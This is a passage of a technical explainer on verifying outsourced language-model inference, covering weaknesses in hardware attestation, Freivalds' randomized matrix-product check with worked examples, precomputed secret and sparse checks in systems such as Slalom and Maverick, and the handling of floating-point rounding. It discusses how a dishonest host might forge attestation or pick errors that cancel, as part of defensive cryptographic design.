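where only k and the signing key d are secret, so anyone who knows k can solve for d.

Researchers used a stolen key to sign reports for machines that had no TDX protection. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran a language-model application that passed the checks without being protected. A forged report removes both privacy and integrity, because the client encrypts its prompt for a key that the host owns, and the host can then read the prompt and answer with any model.

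*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on integrity in which an interposer drops selected writes to memory, leaving stale data in place. Suppose a program changes a stored value from 5 to 6. If the write is dropped, the next read returns 5, which still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of both the server's software and its board (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), and a host has both.

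### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their products. Intel states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It did not plan to list Battering RAM or a related attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors against Battering RAM's method. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope. According to Hornetz and colleagues, the TDX threat model also excludes side channels such as the one in TDXRay, leaving developers to deal with them.

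Intel updated its revocation lists so that reports from the TEE.fail team's public demonstration should now fail, but revocation works only for stolen keys that Intel knows about. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware because the encryption engine is part of the processor.

For now, the main defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist interposers better, since someone has to physically install the interposer board. But ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is, and a key stolen from a server in someone's garage can sign reports that look as valid as any other. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that the virtual machine runs in a particular provider's data centre.

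The server's location matters even more if an attacker can divert the client's connection to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the client encrypted its data for a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

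Proof of location helps against outsiders and small operators with machines of their own, but not against the data centre's owner, whose staff can open the server. A client that distrusts the owner has to assume that the owner could defeat attested hardware with some skill and perhaps $1,000.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even with sound hardware, a matching hash shows only that the expected program started, not that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code, but the running program may still differ from that source if someone tampered with the build. Their first remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source and check that they get identical files. Without one, they suggest using binary analysis to compare the compiled program with the source.

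An audited program can also have bugs. If the host exploits one to take over the program after launch, the measurements from startup still match.

The report may not identify the model either. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave runs a loader that works with many models, and the weights arrive later, so the report could contain the same hash for an expensive model and a cheap one. To rule out a swap, the loader has to hash the weights it loads and include the result in something the enclave signs, and the client has to know which hash to expect.

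Attestation also does not cover matrix products that an enclave hands to an ordinary GPU, so either the enclave or the client has to check those results. A check inside the enclave is only as reliable as the enclave, but the client can rely on a check run on its own machine even if the host forges every attestation report.

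## Checking a matrix product with Freivalds' algorithm

An enclave or client that uses an untrusted GPU to multiply matrices can check the results with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The check takes on the order of n² steps for n × n matrices. The fastest multiplication algorithm known at the time took on the order of n^2.81 steps, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec, 2016).

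### The algorithm and its proof

The verifier knows two matrices A and B and has received a third, C, which the host claims is their product. The check has four steps.

1. Draw a random vector s with one entry for each column of C. Choose every entry uniformly and independently from a set S of numbers.
2. Compute Bs, then multiply A by the result to get A(Bs).
3. Compute Cs.
4. Accept C if the two vectors are equal, and reject it otherwise.

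Step 2 never multiplies two matrices. Computing (AB)s would give the same vector but would require computing AB, which the verifier wants to avoid.

A correct result always passes, because C = AB implies Cs = (AB)s = A(Bs) for every s.

Now suppose that C is wrong, and let E = AB − C be the matrix of errors. The check passes exactly when Es = 0. Since C is wrong, E has at least one nonzero entry. Call it e, and say that it lies in row i and column j. Entry i of Es is then

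e·sⱼ + R,

where R collects the terms that involve the other entries of s. Imagine that the verifier draws those other entries first, which settles R, and draws sⱼ last. The check can pass only if e·sⱼ + R = 0, so sⱼ has to equal −R/e. That is one particular number. The verifier draws it with probability 1/|S| if it belongs to S, where |S| is the size of the set, and never draws it otherwise. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/|S|. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, call this way of arguing the principle of deferred decisions.

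The bound holds no matter how the host chose C or how much computing power the host has. The bound does not depend on the size of the matrices or the number of wrong entries.

Dividing by e is safe in a finite field, where the modulus is prime. With other moduli the bound can fail. Modulo 6, for example, an error of e = 2 with R = 0 passes when sⱼ is 0 or 3, which happens one time in three instead of one time in six. Freivalds' original version draws only zeros and ones and needs no division. If an error passed with both sⱼ = 0 and sⱼ = 1, then R and e + R would both be zero, so e would be zero. The 0/1 version therefore also works on ordinary integers. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) contrasts it with a later variant that needs fewer random bits but a larger set of numbers.

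To reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result, a verifier repeats the check with k independent vectors and accepts only if all pass. The soundness error falls to 1/|S|ᵏ. Repetition causes no false alarms, since a correct result passes every time. The table shows how many vectors reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, the target that Merbaum and colleagues set for a single product.

| Entries of s | Chance that a wrong product passes one vector, at most | Vectors needed for 2⁻⁴⁰ |
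|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 in 2 | 40 |
| Field modulo 101 | 1 in 101 | 7 |
| Field modulo 2²⁴ − 3 | 1 in 16.8 million | 2 |
| Field modulo 2³¹ − 1 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 2 |
| Field modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 | 1 in 2.3 quintillion | 1 |

Xue and colleagues use the largest of these fields with three vectors by default, which gives an error below 2⁻¹⁸² per product.

### A worked example

Let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], so that AB = [19 22; 43 50].

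The host changes 50 to 51 and returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. There are four possible vectors with two entries that are each 0 or 1.

| s | Bs | A(Bs) | Cs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejected |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejected |

The error is in the second column, so the check misses it whenever the second entry of s is 0, which happens half the time. Repeating the check with ten independent vectors would reduce the probability of missing the error to 1/1,024.

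A wrong product passes the check at most half the time when the vector's entries are random 0s and 1s. If the host had added 1 to 43 and 2 to 50, C would pass only for the vector (0, 0), which is drawn a quarter of the time.

The verifier can instead draw each entry of s from 0 to 100 and compute modulo 101. If it draws s = (37, 58), then Bs = (533, 723) ≡ (28, 16), and A(Bs) ≡ (60, 148) ≡ (60, 47). The host's matrix gives Cs = (1979, 4549) ≡ (60, 4). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects C. The error still passes only if the second entry of s is 0, which is true of 101 of the 10,201 possible vectors, or one in 101.

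### Why the check has to be random

Engineers have long used fixed checksums to detect hardware faults in matrix products. Huang and Abraham's standard scheme compares row and column sums, but *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many error patterns satisfy its constraints. Such patterns are unlikely to arise by accident, but a malicious host can choose one. In the example, it could return [20 21; 42 51], where all four entries are wrong but every row and column has the correct sum.

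More elaborate fixed tests cannot match the speed of the random one. Chen (2026) proved in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* that, for matrices with real entries, an exact check without randomness has the same exponent as multiplication. With the multiplication exponent at 9/4, such a check needs on the order of n^2.25 steps.

Another option is to recompute a few randomly chosen entries of C. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the known methods. It works well if many entries are wrong, but will probably miss the error if the host altered only one.

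### The cost at model size

Consider a weight matrix W with 8,192 rows and columns and a prompt of 1,024 tokens. During prefill, the hidden states form a matrix X with one column per token, and the host returns Y = WX. Computing this product in the usual way takes

8,192 × 8,192 × 1,024 ≈ 68.7 billion multiplications.

The check with one random vector takes

- 8,192 × 1,024 ≈ 8.4 million for Xs,
- 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 67.1 million for W(Xs), and
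- 8,192 × 1,024 ≈ 8.4 million for Ys.

The total is about 83.9 million multiplications, 819 times fewer than recomputing all of Y. With two vectors, it is still about 410 times fewer. If the verifier instead used 83.9 million multiplications to recompute individual entries of Y, it could check 10,240 of the 8.4 million entries, and would catch a single altered entry only once in 819 attempts.

For a d × d weight matrix and N tokens, the product takes d²N multiplications and the check takes d² + 2dN. The saving is therefore a factor of

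dN / (d + 2N).

| Tokens checked together | Product | Check, one vector | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1 million | 67.1 million | none |
| 16 | 1.07 billion | 67.4 million | 16 times |
| 128 | 8.59 billion | 69.2 million | 124 times |
| 1,024 | 68.7 billion | 83.9 million | 819 times |
| 8,192 | 550 billion | 201 million | 2,731 times |

Freivalds' check saves work by replacing thousands of multiplications of W by a vector, one for each token, with a single one. It saves nothing when there is only one token, because X is then a single column x and s is a single number, so computing W(xs) takes as much work as computing Wx. The full check takes 16,384 more multiplications than computing the answer directly. During decoding, an enclave that serves many users can recover part of the saving by checking one token from each user together. A client with a single conversation has to prepare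 part of the check in advance, which is possible because the weights stay the same from token to token.

The saving in time is usually smaller than the saving in multiplications. The check reads 83.9 million numbers and uses each once, so memory speed limits it, whereas the GPU uses each weight 1,024 times. A verifier that needs several random vectors should multiply by all of them in one pass, so it reads each matrix only once. Xue and colleagues make the check optional in their design because reading small matrices may take longer than multiplying them directly, and they switch it off in every configuration they evaluate.

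Memory size and traffic can matter too. At four bytes per number, W takes 268 megabytes, more than twice the 128 megabytes of protected memory in the enclaves that Tramèr and Boneh used. For this reason, they found checks on whole batches impractical there. The verifier also needs all of Y, which is 33.6 megabytes. A remote client on a one-gigabit-per-second connection would wait about 0.27 seconds to receive this one product.

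The same check works for the two matrix products inside attention. For 1,024 tokens and an attention head of width 128, computing the scores QKᵀ takes 134 million multiplications, and checking them takes 1.3 million. But the host has to send about a million scores per head, and the check does not cover the softmax that follows. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) split attention into the two products and the softmax, which the verifier computes itself.

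### Conditions for the guarantee

The bound of 1/|S| on the probability of accepting a wrong product holds only if the host delivers C before the verifier draws s, the host cannot predict s, the arithmetic is exact, and the verifier has the true A and B.

**The host must return its result before it sees the random vector s.** Otherwise, it can choose errors that cancel. In the example modulo 101, suppose the host knows that s = (37, 58). It adds 58 to the bottom-left entry of the correct product and subtracts 37 from the bottom-right entry. These errors cancel when the matrix is multiplied by s, because 58 × 37 − 37 × 58 = 0. The bottom row changes from (43, 50) to (0, 13), but the second entry of Cs is 13 × 58 = 754 ≡ 47 (mod 101), the same as for the correct product.

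Alpay and Başaran carried out this attack on GPU results. They changed a product by half of its overall size, and it passed a check whose random vector they had published in advance. Comparing several machines did not help when all of them returned the same wrong result, as four identical copies agreed and passed. To prevent the attack, they derive the vector from a hash of the claimed result, so that any change to the result also changes the vector. Anyone can then repeat the check later without a secret.

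With a hash, though, the host can run the check privately and try wrong results until one passes. At a soundness error of 1 in 16.8 million, this takes about 16.8 million attempts, which is feasible for a server. A design that uses a hash should therefore aim for a much smaller error, such as 2⁻¹²⁸. If the verifier instead keeps s secret, the host can test each wrong result only by submitting it and risking rejection.

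To keep the host from swapping C after the check, the protected module in Xue and colleagues' design copies C into protected storage and hashes it before drawing s. All later steps read only that copy.

**The host cannot predict the vector.** A poor source of randomness can be as bad as publishing s. Suppose the verifier generates s from the current time, and the host can narrow that time to 1,000 possibilities. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each row of E has 1,024 entries. Requiring a row's product with each of the 1,000 candidate vectors to be zero gives 1,000 equations in 1,024 unknowns. These always have a nonzero solution, so the host can find an error that passes for every possible seed. The verifier should use a cryptographic random number generator with a long secret seed.

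**The check assumes exact arithmetic.** In floating-point arithmetic, A(Bs) and Cs can differ slightly even when the host is honest, because they round at different points. Rounding can also hide an error. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so an error of 1 can disappear when the verifier adds it to a large number. If the verifier accepts small differences, a host can hide errors within that tolerance, so the check needs a different analysis.

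Working in a finite field avoids rounding, but a wrong entry can pass the check if it differs from the correct one by a multiple of the prime p. If the host returns 151 instead of 50 in the example, the check modulo 101 passes for every s, because 151 and 50 differ by 101. The verifier should therefore reject any entry outside the range 0 to p − 1. The prime also has to be large enough for every value in the correct computation, or two different correct results could be equal modulo p. When values can be negative, the range has to leave room for both signs.

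The check assumes that the verifier has the true matrices. It shows only that C is the product of the A and B that the verifier used. If a client downloads its copy of the weights from the host, the host can supply a smaller model, compute with it correctly and pass every check. A client that uses an open model can prevent this by comparing a hash of its copy with one published by the model's developer. An enclave that keeps the weights in outside memory has to check them each time it reads them, because the host could otherwise change them between computing the product and the enclave's check of it.

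The client of a closed model does not have the weights, so it cannot compute W(Xs) itself. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that an auditor cannot compute it from a commitment to the weights alone. The auditor also needs the weights, a verifiable way to open the commitment, or another kind of proof.

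## Checking one token at a time

During decoding, each weight matrix W multiplies a single vector x, so a plain Freivalds check saves no computation. The verifier therefore has to do the most computationally intensive part of the check before the prompt arrives and then reuse the result. Tramèr and Boneh did this in 2018 with a random vector that the verifier keeps secret. In 2026, Merbaum and colleagues found a way to do this preparation without a secret, so one party can publish the result for everyone to use.

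### A secret check prepared in advance

In the previous section, the verifier used a random vector to combine the columns of the result, one for each token. A single token gives only one column, so the verifier combines the rows instead.

1. Before any prompt arrives, draw a random vector s with one entry for each row of W. Compute v = Wᵀs, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and store both s and v.
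2. Receive y from the host, which claims that y = Wx.
3. Accept if s·y = v·x, and reject otherwise.

A correct y always passes, because v·x = s·(Wx). If y is wrong, the error e = y − Wx has at least one nonzero entry, and the test passes only if s·e = 0. By the same argument as for the full Freivalds check, this happens with probability at most 1/|S|, where the verifier draws the entries of s from the set S.

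For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the two dot products take 16,384 multiplications, while computing Wx takes 67.1 million, or 4,096 times as many. Preparing v takes as much work as one ordinary product, so checking takes less total work than recomputing once v has been used for two products.

For example, working modulo 101, let W = [2 −1; 3 4] and s = (37, 58). Then v = (248, 195) ≡ (46, 94). For x = (1, 2), the correct result is y = (0, 11), and both sides of the test equal 32. If the host returns (0, 12), the left side becomes 58 × 12 = 696 ≡ 90, so the verifier rejects the result.

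### Slalom and small image models

Tramèr and Boneh built this check into Slalom, their system for image classifiers. The untrusted GPU multiplies by the weights, and the enclave checks each result and runs the non-linear steps, such as activation functions. In VGG16, one of their test networks, the non-linear steps take about 1.5% of the computation. If the input doesn't have to be hidden, the GPU can run the whole network and return its intermediate results at the end.

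The field has p = 2²⁴ − 3 elements because single-precision numbers, which GPUs handle quickly, represent whole numbers exactly only up to 2²⁴. The enclave draws the entries of s between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹ and tests each layer with two such vectors, which gives a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in 22 billion.

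The preparation also saves memory. VGG16's weights take 550 megabytes, far more than the enclave's protected memory can hold. With the secret check, the enclave can use the same s throughout and store one vector v per layer instead of the weights, which reduces memory use to 36 megabytes.

Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as an enclave running the whole network. VGG16 gained the most, at 20.3 times. The standard version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, had a speedup of only 3.6 times because it does so few multiplications per layer that checking them saves less.

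These speedups were measured on networks with at most 138 million weights, with the enclave running on a single thread of a desktop processor. Newer enclaves can use far more memory, so the speedups would be different today. The same check works for language models. In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, a 2026 protocol for auditing providers of open models, the verifier keeps secret Freivalds vectors for the weight matrices. Checking one token of Llama 70B in full takes about 10 milliseconds on a CPU. According to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, recording the data for these audits adds 12 to 14% to the provider's work during generation.

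### Why the vector must stay secret

As with the full Freivalds check, a host that knows s can choose errors that cancel, so the verifier must hide s for as long as it reuses s. The verifier must also hide v, because the host knows W and can solve v = Wᵀs for s if W is invertible.

The verifier can safely reuse s for a limited number of checks. Tramèr and Boneh note that n checks with the same secret s increase the soundness error at most n-fold. For Qwen3-32B, with 257 products per token at 2⁻⁴⁰ each, the bound reaches about 1 in 4,300 after a million tokens and 23% after a billion. Adding a third vector of the same kind would lower the bound for a billion tokens to about 1 in 4.5 million.

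This bound covers a verifier that keeps using s after rejecting a result. Each rejection rules out some of the host's guesses about s, but correct results always pass and so reveal nothing about it. If the verifier discards s at the first rejection, the attack ends unless the host's first wrong result passes. The chance that any wrong result passes then stays at 2⁻⁴⁰ for each secret, however many correct results came before. If a verifier keeps s and an error ever passes, the host can add the same error to later results for that matrix, and it will pass every time.

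Replacing s means recomputing Wᵀs for every weight matrix, which requires reading the whole model. This took Merbaum and colleagues more than seven seconds for Qwen3-32B on a desktop computer, most of it spent reading 32 gigabytes of weights from disk.

### A sparse challenge and an error-correcting code

Merbaum and colleagues reduce the computation needed for a new challenge by making most of its entries zero. If 31 of the 8,192 entries in e are nonzero, computing Wᵀe uses only 31 rows of W and takes about 254,000 multiplications.

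On its own, this check rarely catches a careful host. If the host alters a single entry of y, the check can detect the change only if e is nonzero at that position. The probability of that is 31 in 8,192, so the check misses the error 99.6% of the time.

An error-correcting code solves this by spreading the error out. It turns a list of numbers into a longer list, and if the original list has any nonzero entry, the longer one has many. For example, a code can turn the pair (a, b) into the values of the line a + bz at z = 0, 1, …, 7, computed modulo 101. Unless the line is zero everywhere, it is zero at most once, so at least seven of the eight values are nonzero.

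Suppose the host again returns (0, 12) instead of (0, 11). The error is (0, 1), and checking one entry at random would miss it half the time. After encoding, the error becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7), and checking one position at random misses it only one time in eight.

The client can run this test without knowing the correct answer, because the weight matrix can be encoded in advance. For W = [2 −1; 3 4], the encoded row at position z is (2 + 3z, −1 + 4z). At z = 5 this is (17, 19), and its product with x = (1, 2) is 55. The client then encodes the host's y at the same position and checks whether it also gets 55. The correct result gives 0 + 5 × 11 = 55, while the wrong one gives 60.

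In general, G is the matrix that defines the code, and the preparation computes Q = GᵀW. For each check, the client encodes y as Gᵀy, draws a sparse vector e and tests whether

e·(Gᵀy) = (Qᵀe)·x.

In their timing tests, Merbaum and colleagues use a code that makes the list eight times longer and is designed to make at least half the entries of any encoded error nonzero. The chance that 31 random positions all miss the nonzero entries is then at most 2⁻³¹. The check can also fail if the chosen entries cancel, which has a probability of at most 1/(p − 1) for their 31-bit prime p. The soundness error is therefore about one in a billion, and running the check twice reduces it to about 2⁻⁶⁰. Because they generate the code at random, the full bound also includes a small probability that it spreads errors less well than intended.

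The table compares the methods for one vector and an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, with two challenges in a 31-bit field.

| Method | Multiplications | Data needed for a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the product | 67.1 million | not applicable |
| Secret prepared check | 32,768 | all 8,192 rows of W |
| Sparse check with a new challenge | about 655,000 | up to 62 rows of Q |

### Why anyone can check the preparation

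Q contains no secret, and anyone can compute it because the code and the weights are public. A server or a third party can therefore publish one copy for all clients that use the model. A client that does not trust the publisher can recompute Q once and compare, or the publisher can attach a proof that Q is correct.

Someone the client trusts has to check Q, because if the host supplied a Q made from different weights, results from those weights would pass. The preparation is public, but the challenge e has to stay hidden until the host has committed to y, as in any Freivalds check.

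The client spent 7.27 milliseconds on a matrix with 16,384 rows. The check alone took 3.95 milliseconds, 34 times less than the multiplication. The check also accounted for only about half of the preparation time. In a separate comparison at 4,096 rows, over a much larger field, the protocol took 0.42 seconds from start to finish, compared with 1.06 seconds for a specialised protocol by Dumas and Zucca and 82.2 seconds for a general-purpose proof.

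### Combining many checks

A client can check several tokens together if they go through the same matrix W. It multiplies each token's x and y by a random number that the host does not know, and adds the results to two running totals, one for x and one for y. It then tests once whether W times the x total equals the y total. If any y is wrong, the test fails except with probability 1/p. This is the ordinary Freivalds check, except that the sparse test replaces the one multiplication by W that the client would otherwise have to do.

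Checks on different matrices are harder to combine because the client would have to add up rows of a different Q for each matrix. Merbaum and colleagues have the server do that work too.

1. The client waits until it has received every y. It then draws one sparse vector e and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes Qᵀe for every matrix of the same shape and returns the results.
3. The client checks these results with a second code and a second sparse vector. Since both vectors are sparse, it needs only a small block of prepared numbers.
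4. The client uses the checked results to test the original products.

Using the same e for every matrix does not weaken the check. The batch passes only if every product passes, so a wrong product still has to pass its own check to go undetected. This method requires an extra exchange of messages and some extra work from the server, and the client has to draw a new e each time because the server has seen the old one.

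### Using a large model from a laptop

Maverick, the system that Merbaum and colleagues built around this protocol, has a verification-only mode in which the client sends the prompt and the server runs the whole model. The server streams back each token and the result of every product with a weight matrix. The client runs the normalisation, attention and activation steps on those results to get the input to each product, and checks that the server's output matches. It also checks that each token is the one with the highest score. If the model picks tokens at random instead, the client and server have to agree on a random seed beforehand, or the server could choose among the plausible tokens.

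The client sends nothing after the prompt, so a slow round trip does not reduce tokens per second. But the client must reproduce the server's non-linear steps exactly, which requires careful rounding.

Merbaum and colleagues tested a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU. Both connected to servers in data centres at one gigabit per second. For comparison, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B on both machines with llama.cpp. Neither machine could run Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters.

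| Model and client | Tokens per second | Compared with running locally | Client storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, laptop | about 8 | over 200 times faster | 1.65 GB |
| Qwen3-32B, desktop | about 18 | 81 to 110 times faster | 31 GB |
| Llama 4, laptop | 7 to 15 | cannot run locally | 3.3 GB |
| Llama 4, desktop | 24 to 33 | cannot run locally | 39 GB |

Across both machines, the speedup for Qwen3-32B ranged from 81 to 270 times, partly because the model does not fit in either computer's memory and llama.cpp has to read some of it from disk for every token. A computer with enough memory would gain much less. The Llama 4 results are better evidence that the method is useful, since a laptop checked a model of that size at a speed suitable for conversation. By comparison, FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system from Anthropic, needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of the same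 model.

Llama 4 runs faster than the much smaller Qwen3-32B on the same client because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The server therefore has fewer results to send.

### Bandwidth and storage

The network connection limits the speed in most of the Qwen3-32B tests. At one gigabit per second, the 13.8 megabytes for each token take about 0.12 seconds to download, which limits the laptop to roughly eight tokens per second. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, each token would take more than a second. The laptop must also download the results for every prompt token before it can verify the first token of the answer. If each prompt token needs a similar amount of data, a 1,024-token prompt requires roughly 14 gigabytes, which would take almost two minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

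A client with a GPU can reduce this traffic by computing some of the products itself. The desktop stored 71 of the 256 matrices in the layers of Qwen3-32B, which cut the traffic to 7.1 megabytes per token and roughly doubled the speed. It also processed the prompt on its own GPU, loading the weights from disk once for all the prompt tokens, so it produced the first token 7 to 11 times sooner than llama.cpp. The laptop was only about twice as fast as llama.cpp to the first token.

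The laptop needs little storage because it prepares its challenges in advance and then deletes the weights. For Qwen3-32B, the challenges and the scaling factors for the weights take 84 megabytes, and the table of initial token vectors takes 1.57 gigabytes. The laptop keeps the challenges secret and reuses them for every request. The check then works like Slalom's because, with s = Ge, the stored vector Qᵀe equals Wᵀs, so the same rules about secrecy and rejected results apply.

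Q is useful when the client replaces its challenges often. For Qwen3-32B, Q takes up 256 gigabytes, even with a more compact code that only doubles the length of the list. The desktop could prepare new challenges in about 1.5 seconds by reading 747 megabytes of Q, but needed more than seven seconds using the weights. When the client replaced its challenges after every request, throughput on short requests was 1.5 to 3 times as high with Q. Q made no difference for a 512-token prompt with a 128-token answer, because the desktop could finish preparing challenges from the weights in the background.

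Most clients can therefore reasonably keep one set of secret challenges and replace it only after a rejection. To replace the set, a client that has deleted the weights would have to download them again, which takes over four minutes for 32 gigabytes at one gigabit per second.

A client can also need little storage if it uses two servers. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that needs 179 megabytes on the client for Llama 2-70B, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally. The client checks the results with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. Both servers may be malicious, but they must not collude. Merbaum and colleagues add that the party preparing the verification data must not collude with the server either, and that the guarantee holds only against servers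 with limited computing power.

### Verifying each token or the whole answer

Maverick's client can verify each token before showing it, or show the tokens immediately and verify them all at the end. Waiting saves little time, because the client can usually verify a token while the next results are arriving. Verifying one token of Qwen3-32B took 8.5 milliseconds on the laptop and 4.8 on the desktop. Waiting made the laptop 6 to 7% faster after prompts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, when its own computation was the bottleneck. For Llama 4, it made the desktop up to 8% faster.

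The risk is that someone acts on an answer before the check has finished. A person reading a draft can throw it away if verification fails, but if a program has already used the answer to make a payment or delete a file, the rejection may come too late. A combined check also doesn't identify which token was wrong. Verifying each token lets the client stop at the first wrong one.

Late verification has one security advantage. The client can draw its challenge after the whole answer has arrived, so the host has no earlier checks with that challenge to learn from. A client that verifies each token needs the challenge from the start and uses it throughout the answer. Because the difference in speed is small, a designer should normally verify each token, and defer the check only if nothing acts on the answer until the client has verified it.

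## Allowing for rounding in real model arithmetic

The checks described so far need exact arithmetic, but language models normally compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. Two honest machines can return slightly different results for the same product, so a verifier that requires equality would reject correct work. A designer can either convert the numbers to integers, so that the verifier can test for equality, or accept any result within a tolerance.

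### Why honest machines disagree

In floating point, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has eight significant bits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a 32-bit format, FP32, which makes such differences smaller but does not remove them.

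Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU splits into pieces and adds in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the order of addition depends on the chip's circuits and on the kernel, the program that the GPU runs for a single operation. The software library chooses a kernel according to the shape of the matrices. Batch size changes that shape, so the result for one prompt can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests affected the result, but their content did not. Repeated runs under identical conditions gave identical bits, except with a few kernels that add partial results in the order they arrive.

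Rounding differences can change the text of an answer. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that used twelve setups differing only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of test questions in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

Freivalds' check rounds at different points on its two sides, even on a single machine, so making every machine add in the same order would not guarantee that the two sides match exactly.

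### Converting the model to whole numbers

Maverick, the system by Merbaum and colleagues, computes its matrix products in a field with p = 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, about two billion. It converts each product as follows.

1. For each row of the weight matrix, take the largest absolute weight and divide it by 127 to get the row's step. Divide the row's weights by this step and round them to integers from −127 to 127.
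2. Add up the absolute values of the integers in each row, and let L be the largest of these sums.
3. Choose a whole number A such that A × L ≤ (p − 1)/2. Scale the input vector so that its largest entry becomes A or −A, and round every entry.
4. The host multiplies the integers. The client checks the result exactly, then multiplies each entry by the two steps to return to floating point.

Step 3 prevents the result from wrapping round the modulus. For example, the elements of the field modulo 101 can stand for the integers from −50 to 50. With weights (7, 8) and input (4, 9), the product is 28 + 72 = 100, which is the same field element as −1. The host returns −1 and passes the check for every random vector, because −1 is the correct answer modulo 101. The client then continues with −1 instead of 100, and a ReLU step would turn that −1 into 0.

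Under Maverick's rule, L = 15, so A can be at most 3. The input step is 9/3 = 3, and (4, 9) rounds to (1, 3). The product is 7 + 24 = 31, which the client multiplies by 3 to get 93. This result is 7% too low, but the product cannot wrap. The real field allows much finer rounding. For a matrix with 8,192 columns, L is at most 8,192 × 127, or about 1.04 million, so A can always be at least 967.

The client returns to floating point after every product, so the integers do not grow from layer to layer. If the whole model ran in the field, each product could multiply the bound by another factor of L, adding up to about 20 bits in this example, and the field would have to be much larger.

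Merbaum and colleagues build the server's floating-point steps between the products only from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, in a fixed order, so that the client can reproduce them exactly. IEEE 754 requires every conforming processor to round these five operations identically. It does not require this of functions such as exponentials, so the researchers avoid the usual mathematics libraries.

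They measured the loss of accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Model | Perplexity before conversion | After conversion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.9435 | 7.9464 | +0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.6744 | 3.6748 | +0.01% |
| Llama 4 | 5.1508 | 5.1414 | −0.2% |

Llama 4's perplexity improved slightly, probably by chance. The changes are small, but the starting versions of Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 already had 8-bit weights, so the table does not include any loss from that earlier compression. The test also used ordinary text in windows of at most 2,048 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning, where one changed token can alter everything after it.

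Integer checks also work across different hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing fine-tuning, needs a matching accelerator type and software to repeat BF16 work, but applies Freivalds checks to integer products on both CPUs and GPUs. The main drawback is that the host must run the integer version of the model, so a client cannot use these checks on an unmodified service.

### Accepting small differences

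If the host keeps its model in floating point, the verifier has to judge how large an error is. In a finite field, multiplying the error in a wrong row by a uniformly random vector is equally likely to give any element, so a tiny error is as easy to detect as a huge one. With real numbers, a tiny error usually gives a tiny difference, which looks like rounding.

The Gaussian variant of Freivalds' check makes this precise. The verifier draws each entry of a vector w from the standard normal distribution and computes A(Bw) − Cw. It accepts if no entry is larger than a tolerance ε in absolute value. Suppose one row of the error matrix C − AB is e. Its product with w is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of e (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If σ is the length of the longest error row, a wrong product passes with probability at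 most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

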